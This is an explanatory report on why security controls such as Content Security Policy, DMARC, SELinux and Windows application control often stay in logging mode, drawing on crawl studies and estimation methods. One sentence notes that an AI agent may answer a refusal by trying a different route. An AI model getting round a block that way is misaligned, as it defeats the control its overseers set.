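The keyword `'unsafe-inline'` permits all inline scripts. With these headers, all three scripts on the product page run, and the browser reports the greeting and the counter as violations of the stricter policy. The first policy blocks scripts from any other company's server. Once the shop has moved the greeting into a file and dropped the counter, it can enforce the stricter policy and start testing the next one.

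As with App Control, a script must satisfy every enforced policy, and adding a report-only policy changes nothing about what the browser blocks.

Roth and colleagues call parallel policies the preferred way to test and deploy tighter restrictions gradually, but found that few sites used them. They suspect that developers are confused about what report-only mode is for, but their data came from archived headers, which don't record what developers understood.

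### Policies that are enforced but weak

If the shop kept the loose policy above, it would be enforcing CSP, but the attacker's inline script would still run. The browser would block a script from an unlisted server, so the attacker would write the code directly into the review. Report URI notes that a site with such a policy can accurately claim to have CSP while remaining exposed to the attack.

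This is another way to leave the rollout incomplete, besides staying in logging mode. The browser enforces the policy, but the policy permits what it was supposed to prevent. It may still help, for example if it tightly limits the servers that a page can contact. That could make it harder for an injected script to send stolen data out, though W3C cautions that one loose directive can leave another route open.

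The shop has better ways to keep its greeting. It can move the code into a file on its own server, or it can use one of the following:

- A hash approves one exact inline script and has the same drawback as a hash rule on Windows, since the policy needs an update whenever a developer changes the greeting.
- A nonce is a random value that the server generates afresh for every response. It puts the value in the policy and on each script it wants to run. An attacker who wrote a review yesterday cannot know today's value, so the browser blocks the injected script.
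- `'strict-dynamic'` lets a script approved by a nonce or hash load further scripts, which spares the shop from listing every server that the counter relies on. The browser then ignores the list of permitted servers. If an attacker can influence which scripts an approved script loads, the policy lets those in too.

Nonces do not cover event handlers, which are pieces of code attached to parts of a page, such as code that runs `doSubmit()` when a button is clicked. Hashes cover them only with an additional keyword. Roth and colleagues found event handlers on the start pages of 180 of the 378 sites that allowed `'unsafe-inline'` in December 2018, and they consider these handlers a likely reason the sites kept it. To remove `'unsafe-inline'`, such a site has to rewrite pages as well as the policy.

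A long list of servers can also be weak. web.dev's *Mitigate cross-site scripting (XSS) with a strict Content Security Policy (CSP)* says a policy based on such a list probably won't stop XSS, because attackers can get around it, and recommends nonces or hashes. A list can even become weaker without being edited, if the registration of a domain on it lapses. Roth and colleagues found that the restaurant site Zomato had allowed scripts from sushissl.com for 39 days while that domain's registration was lapsed. Anyone who registered it could have served scripts that Zomato's policy permitted.

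Airbnb went through several of these stages. According to Roth and colleagues, it began in November 2014 with a report-only policy that allowed scripts from 17 sites. By the time it started enforcing in May 2015, the policy allowed scripts from any server that used HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, including a server rented by an attacker. Over the next two and a half years, Airbnb changed the enforced policy 222 times to keep the hashes of its inline scripts up to date, but still allowed any HTTPS server. It then tested narrower lists in report-only mode and enforced one in January 2018, but returned to the loose policy three days later. In March 2018 it enforced a limited list again, alongside a different report-only policy, and kept the restriction at least until the study's data ended that December. Until 2018, the enforced policy offered little protection against injected scripts.

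The table shows what would happen to the greeting and to an inline script in a malicious review on the shop's page, assuming every policy has a working reporting address.

| What the shop sends | Greeting | Attacker's inline script | Report about the attacker's script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report-only `'self'` | Runs | Runs | Yes |
| Enforced `'self'` | Blocked | Blocked | Yes |
| Enforced `'self' 'unsafe-inline'` | Runs | Runs | No |
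| Enforced `'self' 'unsafe-inline'`, with report-only `'self'` | Runs | Runs | Yes |
| Enforced nonce, which the greeting carries | Runs | Blocked | Yes |

On its own, the enforced policy with `'unsafe-inline'` gives the shop less information about this attack than the strict report-only policy does. The inline script doesn't violate the enforced policy, so the browser sends no report.

However, `'unsafe-inline'` does not always weaken a policy, because browsers ignore it for scripts if the same directive contains a nonce, a hash or `'strict-dynamic'`. Chrome for Developers' *Ensure CSP is effective against XSS attacks* recommends adding it to a nonce-based policy as a fallback for old browsers that do not support nonces. HTTP Archive's *Security*, a survey of websites, found the keyword on 92% of sites that use `script-src`, but some of those sites also use nonces, so the figure overstates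 how many allow every inline script.

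## How often does logging mode become permanent?

The best evidence on how long controls stay in logging mode comes from websites and email, because their settings are public. Anyone can read a website's Content Security Policy in its page headers and a domain's DMARC policy in its DNS records. About half of the popular websites that tested a Content Security Policy in report-only mode between 2012 and 2018 never went on to enforce one. Of the popular email domains that were in monitor-only mode and collecting reports in April 2025, about one in nine had moved to enforcement by December.

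### Websites that tested a policy between 2012 and 2018

Roth and colleagues took the sites that appeared in the top 50,000 of the Alexa popularity ranking in every month from January 2012 to December 2018, and kept the 10,000 with the best average rank that the Internet Archive had copies of. The Archive stores the headers sent with each page, so the researchers could see which policy a site was using when each copy was made. The average site had a copy for 1,031 of the 2,557 days, and the researchers assumed that nothing changed on the days between copies. They also compared 38,129 of the copies with a second archive, Common Crawl, and found differences in 1.9% of them.

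At some point in those years, 449 sites sent a report-only policy that restricted content such as scripts. The table shows what they did afterwards.

| What the site did after testing | Sites | Share of the 449 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced a policy that restricted content | 130 | 29% |
| Enforced a policy, but only for other purposes | 86 | 19% |
| Never enforced any policy | 233 | 52% |

The "other purposes" were simpler uses of CSP. Of the 86 sites, 78 used it to make browsers load everything over HTTPS, and 23 used it to control which other sites may display their pages in a frame. These counts include 15 sites that did both.

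The paper's introduction gives a different figure for the last row, 251 sites (56%). A difference in definition doesn't seem to explain this. A site that never enforced a policy also never enforced one after its test, so the 251 should be no larger than the 233. Both figures are slightly more than half.

The table does not show how many sites left the report-only header in place. Some of the 233 removed it. ResearchGate, a social network for scientists, made 29 attempts at a working enforced policy, switched to report-only mode in September 2018 and dropped CSP eleven weeks later. But some of the 86 sites that enforced something else kept their content policy in report-only mode. AARP, an American organisation for older people, spent November 2017 testing a policy without `'unsafe-inline'` and then put the keyword back. A year later the policy was still report-only, and the site enforced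 only a rule about frames.

The 52% probably also includes sites that were still testing when the study period ended. Pinterest tested its first policy from February to July 2014 before enforcing it, and Airbnb took about as long. A site that started a similar test in the autumn of 2018 would count as never having enforced, even if it did so the following spring. The Archive also strips out policies written into the page itself, so a site that tested with a header and then enforced in a `<meta>` element would also count as never having enforced. That error should be small, because when Roth and colleagues checked the live sites in June 2019, only about 6% of those with CSP relied on `<meta>` alone.

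Roth and colleagues describe these sites as "failing gracefully". On their reading, the operators learned from the reports that enforcement would break the site, and stopped before it did. This fits the 86 sites well, because somebody was evidently still maintaining their headers. Of these sites, 79 had already been testing HTTPS or framing rules in report-only mode, so they enforced the part that worked and dropped the rest. AliExpress, for example, began testing in September 2015, and its list of permitted sources grew to 35 sites. In June 2016 it abandoned the list and allowed content from anywhere, still in report-only mode, and later it enforced only an HTTPS rule. The reading is less certain for the 233 sites, because an operator who studied the reports and decided against enforcement leaves the same headers as one who forgot about the test.

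Most sites that enforced a content policy had not tested it in report-only mode, as far as the archived headers show. In 2018 alone, 478 sites restricted scripts, while 130 moved from a report-only test to enforcement over the whole period. Roth and colleagues suspect that the lack of testing is one of the main reasons enforced policies are so loose.

### What a crawl on a single day finds

Recent figures come from crawls that record what each site sends on one day. Helme (2026), the founder of Report URI, requested the home pages of the million most popular sites on 13 June 2026. Of the 819,002 that responded, 170,057 sent an enforcing CSP header and 9,979 sent a report-only one. Some sites send both, and the counts do not separate them, so at most 5.5% of sites with either header used report-only mode alone.

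CentralCSP's *State of the Web 2026* (2026), a census of 521,442 domains by a vendor of CSP tools, separates domains that only report violations from those that also enforce a policy. Of the 114,974 domains with a policy, 90.8% sent only enforced policies, 6.6% sent only report-only policies and 2.6% sent both. Both crawls can miss policies. For example, many of Report URI's customers use CSP only on account and payment pages, which a crawler that visits only the home page does not load.

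About half of the sites in the study by Roth and colleagues never got past testing, while fewer than 7% of the sites in CentralCSP's census are in report-only mode. The figures differ partly because they are shares of different groups. Roth and colleagues followed sites that had tested a content policy, whereas CentralCSP counted every site with a policy, including the many that never tested one and the many whose policy does something easy, such as controlling framing. In its census, 39.4% of policies contain `script-src`, while 54.8% contain the directive that controls framing.

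Sites that give up and delete the header also disappear from later crawls. Suppose 100 sites start testing a policy each year, spread evenly over the months. After three months, half of them enforce it and the other half never will. If the unsuccessful sites then delete the header, a crawl on any given day finds about 25 sites in report-only mode, all still testing. If they leave it in place, a crawl after four years finds about 210, nearly all of them stalled. A study that followed the sites over time would find in both cases that half never enforce the policy.

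So a crawl cannot show how often tests fail, and we can't learn what today's report-only sites are doing from a study of tests that began before 2019. Any of the 9,979 sites in Helme's count may have started using report-only mode last week or in 2016. A researcher could fill this gap, because Helme has crawled the same ranking every day since 2016 and publishes the raw data, which can be used to look up when each site first sent the header and how long it has kept it.

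### How one company's default changed the figures

A single company can also change the result of a crawl. *Content Security Problems?* (Calzavara, Rabitti and Bugliesi, 2016) found 8,133 sites with CSP among the million most popular in March 2016, and 61.7% of them used report-only mode. Two years earlier, another group had found that 96% of sites with CSP enforced it. The change does not necessarily mean that thousands of operators had begun tests and got stuck.

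Of the sites, 3,432 sent the same report-only policy, apart from the reporting address. All of them ran on Shopify, a platform for online shops that had included the policy by default. Calzavara and colleagues suspected that many owners did not know their site had one. Without the Shopify shops, about a third of the sites were in report-only mode, still far more than in the 2026 crawls.

The same researchers repeated their crawl every week until June 2016. In that time, 26 sites moved from report-only mode to enforcement and 6 moved from enforcement to report-only mode. About one report-only site in 200 therefore moved to enforcement in three months, or fewer than one in 50 if the Shopify shops are excluded. The period was short, but such a low rate makes it unlikely that most of these sites were running a brief test.

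### Enforced policies that still allow inline scripts

Sites that adopt CSP stop at a weak enforced policy much more often than at a report-only one. Helme found `'unsafe-inline'`, the keyword that permits inline scripts, in 79,464 policies, which is 46.8% of the sites with CSP and about eight times the number of sites with a report-only header.

The 46.8% is a rough measure of how many sites remain open to injected scripts. It includes policies with a nonce (24.7% of all policies have one), which cancels the keyword for scripts, and it misses policies that only control framing, which do nothing about scripts but contain no `'unsafe-inline'`. CentralCSP graded the `script-src` directives and failed 89.4% of them. Its standard is strict, and the company gains from finding weak policies, but Roth and colleagues had found something similar in December 2018, when almost 90% of the policies that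 restricted scripts had `'unsafe-inline'` without a nonce or hash to cancel it.

### DMARC's three settings

Email has no built-in check on who sent a message, so an attacker can write one that appears to come from orders@shop.example. DMARC in effect lets the owner of shop.example keep an allowlist of senders and tell other mail systems what to do with messages that fail the check. It relies on two older checks. With SPF, the owner publishes a list of the servers that may send mail for the domain. With DKIM, the sending server adds a digital signature. A message passes DMARC if it passes at least one of these checks for the domain shown in the "From" line.

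The owner also publishes one of three settings for messages that fail:

- `p=none` asks the receiving system to take no action.
- `p=quarantine` asks it to treat the message as suspicious, usually by putting it in the spam folder.
- `p=reject` asks it to refuse the message.

The record can include an address to which receiving systems send reports summarising the mail they have seen from the domain. With `p=none` and such an address, DMARC works like the other logging modes. Suppose the shop has a marketing company send its newsletter but forgets to authorise that company. Under `p=none`, customers still get the newsletter, which `p=reject` would have blocked, and the reports show that it failed the DMARC check. However, the attacker's forged message also arrives under `p=none`.

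A domain's DMARC policy is a request, and receiving systems do not always follow it. *Forward Pass* (2023), a study of email forwarding, found that Microsoft's Outlook quarantined mail that failed DMARC even when the domain's policy was `p=none`, so some domains at `p=none` get a little protection from the receiver. Receivers can also be more lenient than the policy requests. Under the revised DMARC standard, they must not reject a message solely because of `p=reject`, and should quarantine it if they have no other information to judge it by (*New RFC 9989 for DMARC and updated guidance for postmasters*).

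In his June 2026 crawl, Helme found 398,597 sites with a DMARC record. Of these, 204,769 (51.4%) were at `p=none`, 25.1% at `p=quarantine` and 23.4% at `p=reject`. Other recent counts put the share at `p=none` somewhat higher. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) covers the top 1.8 million domains, and its figures work out at 56%. Red Sift's April 2025 figures, for about 13 million records, work out at 67%. Both companies sell DMARC services. Red Sift's share may be the highest because larger samples are likely to contain more small and neglected domains.

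Helme (2026), in *10 Years of Web Security*, writes that the 51.4% "never left monitor-only mode", but a count from one day cannot show that. Some of those domains will have published their first record that month, and others will have tried `p=reject` and gone back to monitoring.

### Email domains followed over time

In *From Matrix to Metrics*, Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026) checked the DMARC records of 100,000 popular domains every day from April to December 2025. At the start, 54,961 domains had a valid record, and 28,133 of those records specified no action on forged mail from either the domain or its subdomains.

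Of those 28,133 domains, 8,508 gave no address for reports. An owner can't use such a record to find the forgotten newsletter, so it is hard to see it as a test.

The other 19,625 had a reporting address, the starting point Länge and colleagues recommend. By December, eight months later, 968 of them had moved to rejecting all failing mail and another 1,257 to at least quarantining it, 11% in total. If 11% of the remaining domains moved every eight months, half of the original group would still not be enforcing after nearly four years. It could well take longer, because the owners who are keenest to enforce move first and the rate should then fall.

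Some domains loosened their policies. Länge and colleagues recorded 80 that moved from monitoring to quarantine and back to monitoring, and 73 whose only change was from full rejection to monitoring. Another 185 started with no record, published one that quarantined failing mail, and then removed it. The researchers attributed these removals to false positives, which is plausible, but they had no contact with the domain owners.

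Many domain owners skip the monitoring stage. Among the 4,069 domains that had no DMARC record in April and published a valid one during the study, 37% went straight to quarantining or rejecting all failing mail. Nearly all the rest began with no enforcement, and half of those gave no address for reports.

An earlier comparison covered far more domains and found even less movement. *Spoofed Emails* (Hureau, Bayer and colleagues, 2024) studied how owners use and misunderstand DMARC, and APNIC's *The D(M)ARC side of the email reporting system* (2024) summarises its scan of 280 million domains. The share of records at `p=none` fell from 67.7% in 2022 to 55.5% in 2023, mostly because new domains started with a stricter setting. Owners who already had a record seldom changed it, so comparing two crawls can suggest progress that few individual domains have made.

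Some records showed signs of neglect. About 29,000 had a placeholder reporting address, such as "address@yourdomain.com", which suggests that someone copied an example and never edited it. Hureau and colleagues found 9,121 nonexistent domain names in the reporting addresses of other records. A stranger could register any of these names and receive the reports.

70% of the domains that went from `p=none` to `p=reject` between 2022 and 2023 had no address for the regular summary reports in 2022. Their owners may have had other ways to check their mail, or may have added an address during the year. Still, many owners seem to have turned on enforcement without the careful log review recommended in the instructions.

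### What the large mail providers' rules changed

In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced that anyone sending their users 5,000 or more emails a day would need a DMARC record. The rules took effect during 2024, and Microsoft adopted similar ones in May 2025. According to Länge and colleagues, all three accept `p=none` and recommend a reporting address but don't require one.

EasyDMARC found that the share of the top 1.8 million domains with a valid DMARC record rose from 29.1% in 2023 to 52.1% in early 2026. The providers' rules are the obvious explanation for much of the increase, though DMARC was already spreading before them.

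The effect on enforcement was weaker. Dark Reading, a trade publication, reported after the first deadlines that the share of DMARC domains with an enforced policy had dropped from 18% to under 14% within a year. This share can fall even while the number of enforcing domains rises, if many new domains start at `p=none`. Red Sift's figures for April 2025, just before Microsoft's rule took effect, show the same pattern on a smaller scale. The number of domains with a DMARC record grew by about 400,000 in a month, and about 260,000 of the increase was at `p=none`.

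These newcomers make it harder to claim that half of all DMARC records are stuck. An owner who published `p=none` only to meet Google's requirement has met it, and may never have been testing or planning to enforce. Helme's 51.4% must include such owners, others who are still testing, and others who forgot. Nobody can tell them apart from the record alone, except perhaps where the reporting address is missing.

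Large organisations are much more likely to have a DMARC record and enforce it. EasyDMARC found that 95% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had a valid record and that more than 80% enforced it. US federal agencies also moved quickly, but under an order to reach `p=reject` within a year (*The Coverage Gap*, 2026).

The providers introduced their own rules in stages too. To avoid blocking legitimate mail, they began with a period of what Proofpoint, an email security company, calls "soft enforcement". Google announced that stricter enforcement would start in November 2025, nearly two years after the first deadline.

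### SELinux and Windows application control

None of these percentages can be used to estimate how often SELinux or the Windows controls stay in logging mode. An outsider can't read a server's SELinux mode or an office computer's App Control policy over the internet, so crawls like Helme's can't measure them. A reliable count would need the machines to report their settings, or an auditor to inspect them.

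Such a count would also have to check each policy and each SELinux domain separately. An organisation can truthfully say in a survey that it uses application control even if all its policies are in audit mode, and SELinux's system-wide setting does not show which domains are permissive.

Permanent logging is probably more common with App Control than with SELinux, because a new App Control policy only logs, while SELinux on Red Hat's systems enforces by default. This is a guess from how the products work, and it assumes that administrators leave defaults alone as often as the Shopify shops did. That assumption may not hold, because administrators who write an App Control policy chose to have one, whereas many of the shop owners did not choose theirs.

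## Why does the log never look clean enough to enforce?

A busy website keeps receiving Content Security Policy violation reports however often its developers correct the policy. Visitors' browsers report scripts the site never sent, some legitimate activity is too rare to show up in a month of logs, and programs change while the administrator is still approving last month's versions. Developers are often told to enforce the policy once the reports stop, and Red Hat similarly tells administrators to switch SELinux to enforcing mode if the log contains no denials. But even an empty log would not show how a program behaves once the control starts refusing its requests.

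### Violations that the website did not cause

Weissbacher, Lauinger and Robertson (2014), in *Why Is CSP Failing?*, followed the standard advice on four of their own websites: two personal pages, an institution's site and a popular online analysis service. They sent a report-only policy that allowed nothing, so that browsers would report everything the pages loaded, and collected over 10 million reports. They worked out which allowlist entry each report required, then checked by hand whether the site really used the item. The table shows the results after they removed duplicate and inconsistent reports.

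| Site | Reports kept | Allowlist entries suggested by the reports | Entries the site needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal page A | 1,100 | 14 | 3 |
| Personal page B | 21,800 | 221 | 14 |
| Institution | 48,000 | 226 | 38 |
| Analysis service | 7.1 million | 1,113 | 22 |

Personal page A contained no scripts, yet a policy based on the reports would have allowed scripts from five outside servers. Many of the unwanted entries on the four sites appeared to come from browser extensions, such as ad blockers, shopping toolbars and a note-taking tool. An extension can insert its own script or image into any page a visitor views, and the browser then checks it against the site's policy. A mobile internet provider also seemed to have added an image to page A while delivering it to the visitor.

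Some extensions are easy to recognise because the reported address begins with `chrome-extension` or `safari-extension`. Weissbacher and colleagues filtered these out, along with a few other unexpected types of address, but this removed fewer than 5% of the wrong entries. Most of the other insertions came from servers that ordinary websites also use.

Counting reports did not separate the two groups either. Only about 4% of reports at the analysis service led to a wrong entry, but browsers reported a price-comparison script from a company called Superfish more than 22,000 times and the site's own progress meter only 9,000 times. An administrator who approved whatever browsers reported most often would therefore approve the Superfish script before the progress meter. An attacker could also distort the counts by sending forged reports.

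On personal page B, browsers reported nearly everything the site needed within two days. The last legitimate item, an embedded YouTube video, took about two weeks to appear, and new unwanted entries arrived at a fairly constant rate throughout that time. Waiting another month to be safe would mostly have given an administrator more entries to check and reject.

These were only four sites, and the researchers, unlike many administrators, knew what their own pages contained. In *How I failed to implement CSP*, Sallai described the same problem on a small blog in 2018. After a few days, a tool had turned the reports into 99 suggested rules, many for addresses inside visitors' own networks. Another was for code.jquery.com, which hosts a widely used script library. Sallai didn't remember using the library but couldn't rule it out, and blocking it might have broken a feature.

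The easiest way to reduce the entries in such a log is to approve what is already there. In 16 months of weekly crawls, Weissbacher and colleagues saw only one of the 10,000 most popular sites move from report-only mode to enforcement. This was dnb.no, a Norwegian financial services site, which collected reports for eight months. Its enforced policy listed 74 sources, including Chrome's extension addresses, and allowed inline scripts. The researchers could not see how the company chose its entries, but someone listing what a bank's website needs would be unlikely to include browser extensions. They concluded that the policy was little better than having none.

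### Filters and what they discard

Large companies also had noisy violation reports. GitHub's *Content Security Policy* (2013) reported that most violations were false positives and that it was usually impossible to tell the site's own errors from those of extensions. GitHub began enforcing its policy anyway. Twitter found its reports noisy, but they revealed possibly infected computers and ordinary bugs in the site. The amount of inline JavaScript on Twitter's main website delayed CSP there, so a perfect filter for the reports would not have been enough.

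Dropbox kept its policy in report-only mode for months before enforcing it. Akhawe (2015), in *[CSP] On Reporting and Filtering*, explained that getting no more reports was an "unreachable" goal because the company could not control its visitors' extensions. Dropbox instead wrote a filter that ignored reports in which the address began with any of a dozen or so prefixes or contained one of about 20 names, including Superfish. The filter also ignored reports with signs that an extension had altered the policy. The remaining reports were more likely to be about something at Dropbox that enforcement would break.

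Other sites have had to do much the same, including GOV.UK, according to its developer manual, *Content Security Policy on GOV.UK*. West (2017) quotes a message in which Neil Matatall of GitHub called filtering critical to making the case for enforcement. Matatall added that Helme, of Report URI, filtered out 64% of the reports he received, although some of those were not CSP reports.

A filter that works for one company can hide real breakage at another. Dropbox ignored every report that mentioned akamaihd.net, a domain of the content delivery company Akamai, because Dropbox did not use Akamai. A site that did use Akamai would have thrown away reports about its own files if it had applied the same filter. Akhawe therefore told readers to check Dropbox's filter list against their own sites before using it.

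Google's *Uncovering potential threats to your web application by leveraging security reports* (2024) describes more general methods for reducing noise in the reports. Noise makes it hard for developers to be confident that they have found all the incompatible code before enforcement. Google groups reports by their underlying cause, so that one faulty button produces one item to fix however many people click on it. It suggests starting with trusted users, such as employees, whose browsers are less likely to contain malware or intrusive extensions. It also treats violations from only a few users as potentially suspicious, reasoning that people who use the same feature should produce the same violations.

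The last two methods can miss legitimate activity. A rule that discounts violations from a handful of users would also discount the accountant's yearly tax tool. Testing with trusted users misses whatever they don't do. Weissbacher and colleagues tried an extreme version of this testing, in which a program crawled the institution's site and reported violations from a clean browser. It found 12 of the 38 legitimate entries, and all but three of the 26 it missed were other addresses for the same content.

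Browser makers could remove much of this noise by not applying a site's policy to extensions. An early version of the CSP standard said a policy should not interfere with them. In 2018, a developer commenting on WebKit's *Some extensions triggers CSP violation reports* noticed that the standard had adopted weaker wording.

This kind of noise should be less of a problem for SELinux and the Windows controls, because the organisation manages the computers and can remove unwanted software. DMARC reports contain a different version of it. As long as anyone forges mail from shop.example, the shop's reports will include the forgeries, which are the messages it wants receivers to refuse.

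### Activity that is too rare for the log

Suppose an administrator could remove all the noise. The log would still contain only what happened during the test. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) describes the general problem with an urn of coloured balls: after drawing some of them, what is the chance that the next ball has a colour you haven't seen yet? I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a simple estimate, which Good published in 1953:

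```
chance that the next event is of a new kind
    ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all events
```

If you remove an event at random from the log, its kind will be missing from the rest only if that kind occurred exactly once. The next event should have about the same chance of being new if it comes from the same mixture as the logged ones, which is why this works.

For example, a large company logs 1,000,000 legitimate violations in 30 days, or about 33,000 a day. The administrator groups them by cause and finds 400 kinds that occurred once. The estimated share of future events that will be of new kinds is 400 divided by 1,000,000, or 0.04%. Even if the administrator approves every kind in the log and starts enforcing the next morning, the control will block about 13 legitimate events that day.

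A longer test helps, but slowly. The related Good–Toulmin estimator, which *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) also describes, predicts how many new kinds will appear in further observations. For a second period as long as the first, it takes the number of kinds seen once, subtracts the number seen twice, adds the number seen three times, and so on. If the company had seen 400 kinds once, 150 twice, 70 three times and 30 four times, with the numbers continuing to shrink, it could expect roughly 300 new kinds in its second month.

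The Good–Turing estimate assumes that events are independent and come from a mixture that does not change (*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, 2017). Under those conditions its bias is tiny, so over many such logs the overestimates and underestimates would nearly cancel out. A single estimate can be further off, and *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) notes that when the true chance is very small, the estimate can remain wrong by a large factor however many events there are.

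Real logs break both assumptions. A program that runs once may produce 50 violations in a minute, so those kinds of violation don't look rare and the estimate comes out too low. SELinux in permissive mode logs repeated denials only once, which makes nearly every kind look rare, so the formula is useless there without another source of counts. Noise also inflates the estimate, because a strange browser extension on one visitor's computer counts as a kind seen once.

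The dates the log covers matter more. A program that runs on one random day a year has about an 8% chance of appearing in a 30-day log, so a company with 50 such programs will probably see about four of them. A job that runs only at the end of the financial year can't appear in a log from the middle of it, and no analysis of that log can reveal it. The administrator can ask each department what it runs at the end of the quarter and the year, and run those jobs during the test. This would catch the tax tool if the accountant remembered to mention it.

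### New needs keep arriving

The administrator could log for a full year to catch the yearly jobs, but by then staff will have installed new programs and suppliers will have updated the old ones.

Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, can be used to estimate the amount of unfinished work. In a queue that is neither growing nor shrinking over the long run, the average number of items waiting equals their arrival rate multiplied by their average wait. If 20 new legitimate needs arise each week, and each takes two weeks to get from the first log entry to the allowlist, then on average 20 × 2 = 40 needs are outstanding.

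The administrator in this example may approve 20 programs a week without making any mistakes and still find about 40 legitimate programs in the log that enforcement would block each time they look. If the needs arise independently and the administrator handles each one separately, the chance of finding none outstanding at a given moment is about 4 in a billion billion. An administrator who waits for zero before enforcing would therefore leave the control in logging mode for good. If the administrator can approve only 15 programs a week, the backlog grows by five every week.

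Organisations can shorten the wait or reduce the number of new needs. Publisher rules and trusted updaters reduce new needs because an update from an approved source requires no new entry. Airbnb used a much looser rule of this kind, and its history shows the rule's drawbacks.

Airbnb's first report-only policy allowed 17 sites, and the list had grown to 21 by 27 March 2015. The next day Airbnb replaced the list with a rule that allowed any HTTPS server. Outside suppliers could then move their scripts to another HTTPS server without causing a violation, but the policy also allowed scripts from an attacker's HTTPS server. Airbnb switched CSP off altogether eight days after it began enforcing this policy, and turned it back on 13 days later. From then until December 2017, it had to update the hashes of its inline scripts about once every four days.

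Airbnb sent its first report-only header in November 2014 but did not settle on a limited list of allowed sites until March 2018, 40 months later. According to Roth and colleagues, the final list had 33 sites, and Airbnb added only two sites to its enforced list during the rest of that year. The hashes of its inline scripts kept changing almost daily, so Airbnb would still have been waiting to enforce if it had required a policy that needed no more corrections. It was able to enforce because it could change the policy as often as it changed its pages.

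Roth and colleagues tried to find the causes of 106 changes to Airbnb's list of servers. They could match only 10 to changes on its start page, and another 15 after searching the pages linked from it. The rest may have come from deeper pages or from outside suppliers, whose scripts can load further scripts without the site's developers doing anything.

Advertising is an extreme case of this. Weissbacher and colleagues crawled three large sites repeatedly and counted how many more allowlist entries the later crawls called for:

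| Site | Entries after the first crawl | Number of later crawls | Total new entries in them |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | 285 | 4 | 161 |
| CNN | 116 | 4 | 8 |
| Twitter | 20 | 2 | None |

The BBC and CNN showed similar amounts of advertising, but the BBC loaded it straight into the page, where an automatic auction could bring in a different company's scripts on each visit. CNN put its advertisements in a separate frame, which the main page's policy does not cover. The BBC could have logged for years without completing its list, but redesigning its pages would have removed most of the new entries.

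This work continues after enforcement begins. The same researchers crawled GitHub, which was already enforcing CSP, and found that its blog failed to load some resources because the policy had no entries for them.

### How programs react to a refusal

In logging mode, the control allows every request a program makes. Under enforcement, a blocked request returns an error, and what the program does next depends on how its developers handled that error. The tax tool might crash when it can't read a settings file, or carry on with default settings. It might retry every second and fill the log. It might also look for the file in another folder, which the policy may or may not allow.

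The log can therefore make enforcement look worse than it would be. Programs often request access they don't need, which is why SELinux policies contain rules that refuse such requests without logging them. Some violations also occur only because logging mode allowed an earlier one. If the shop's visitor counter loads five more scripts, a report-only policy can produce six violations. Under enforcement, the browser would block the counter before it could load the others, so the administrator has only one decision to make, about the counter itself.

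The log can also make enforcement look safer than it would be. A program's code for handling a refusal doesn't run until a request is refused, so the test doesn't reveal violations or faults in that code. Some Windows checks, such as the one on COM objects, have no audit mode. The effects of enforcement are even harder to predict with AI agents, since an agent may respond to a refusal by trying a different route.

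GitHub (2016) illustrates how hard it is to predict a rule's effects. Its engineers wanted to add `form-action`, a CSP directive that limits where a page's forms can send data. They looked for forms that sent data to other sites, found none, and expected no trouble. When they enabled the new policy for employees only, a problem appeared at once. When a user allows another company's application to use their GitHub account, a form sends the approval to GitHub, which redirects the browser to the application's site. CSP counts the redirect as part of sending the form, so the policy did not allow it.

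Adding an entry to the allowlist was impractical because GitHub used one fixed policy for every page and the redirect could lead to any application's site. The engineers first thought they would have to drop the directive, but then they found that CSP ignored a different type of redirect and rewrote the page to use it.

This case shows that experienced engineers who had studied their own code were wrong about what a rule would affect, and that a small trial quickly exposed the mistake. It doesn't prove that logs miss such problems, because a report-only policy might have revealed the redirect too. Comparing the violations logged before enforcement with the faults users reported afterwards would give better evidence, but published comparisons are hard to find.

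Browser extensions also make it harder to tell from the log what enforcement will break. Reports about Superfish and a password manager look much alike, and an administrator may reasonably filter out both. Under enforcement, the browser blocks both. Few people would miss Superfish, but a customer whose password manager stops working may blame the site. In 2013 GitHub found that its policy caused problems for the popular password manager LastPass and contacted its developers.

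### Which stopping rules can an organisation meet?

GitHub and Dropbox both enforced their policies while browsers were still sending reports, so neither required an empty log first. The table compares that requirement with three other conditions for enforcement.

| Condition for enforcement | Can an organisation meet it? |
|---|---|
| No entries in the log | Perhaps on a kiosk that does the same tasks every day, but not on a busy public website |
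| No legitimate violation still waiting for approval | Not where new needs arise every week and take days to approve |
| No new kind of legitimate violation for 30 days | On stable systems, though it says nothing about yearly jobs |
| Legitimate blocks below an agreed rate, with a quick way to repair them | Yes, in most offices and on most websites |

Under the last condition, the question becomes how much disruption the company will accept. If the company in the Good–Turing example has 5,000 employees, 13 blocks a day works out to about one per employee per year. The rate should also fall as the administrator approves the new kinds. A company might well accept that, and it can estimate the rate from its own log before enforcing.

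Approval time matters as much as the rate at which new needs arise. If 20 new needs arise each week and each takes two weeks to approve, enforcement would leave about 40 legitimate programs blocked at any time, which few offices would tolerate. If the help desk can approve a program within two working hours, the average falls to one, with no change to the software or the log. An organisation that can't speed up its approvals has a good reason not to enforce, and more logging won't change that.

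A small trial under enforcement is the best way to check both numbers, because it shows reactions to refusals, which no log contains. The company could enforce the policy on 100 computers for a few weeks, count the help desk calls and time the repairs.

An average rate counts all blocks equally, which is wrong for some systems. One blocked program in a power station, or in a payroll office on the last day of the month, can do more harm than a year of ordinary interruptions. For such systems, the administrator needs a separate list of the programs that must not fail and has to run each one under enforcement beforehand. If even one unexpected block would be unacceptable, as it may be in an industrial control system, no amount of logging can guarantee that enforcement is safe.

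## Why do organisations not switch enforcement on when they could?

An organisation can have a log good enough to justify enforcement and still leave the control in logging mode. Enforcement takes paid work that brings in no customers, and when it breaks something, everybody knows who switched it on. Waiting another week seems to do almost no harm, and some auditors will pass a control that only logs. Interviews with developers support the point about cost. There is less evidence on blame and postponement, and much of it comes from economic models and from experiments on other kinds of work.

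### Time and money

In *12 Angry Developers*, Roth, Gröber and colleagues (2021) interviewed 12 web developers who had worked on a Content Security Policy, then watched each developer write one for a small note-taking website. The researchers had filled the site with inline scripts, event handlers and outside libraries, which make a policy harder to write.

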